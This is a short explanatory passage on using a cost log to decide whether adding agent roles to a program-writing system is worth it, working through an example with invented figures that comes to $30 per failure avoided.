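Developers can use the cost log to judge whether an extra role is worth the money. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single agent costs $0.50 per program and 85% of its programs do what the user asked, while a team costs $2.00 per program and succeeds 90% of the time. For every 100 programs, the team costs $150 more and avoids five failures, which is $30 per failure avoided. The team is the better choice if finding and repairing a failed program costs more than $30, but it wastes money if a person can fix the program in a few minutes.
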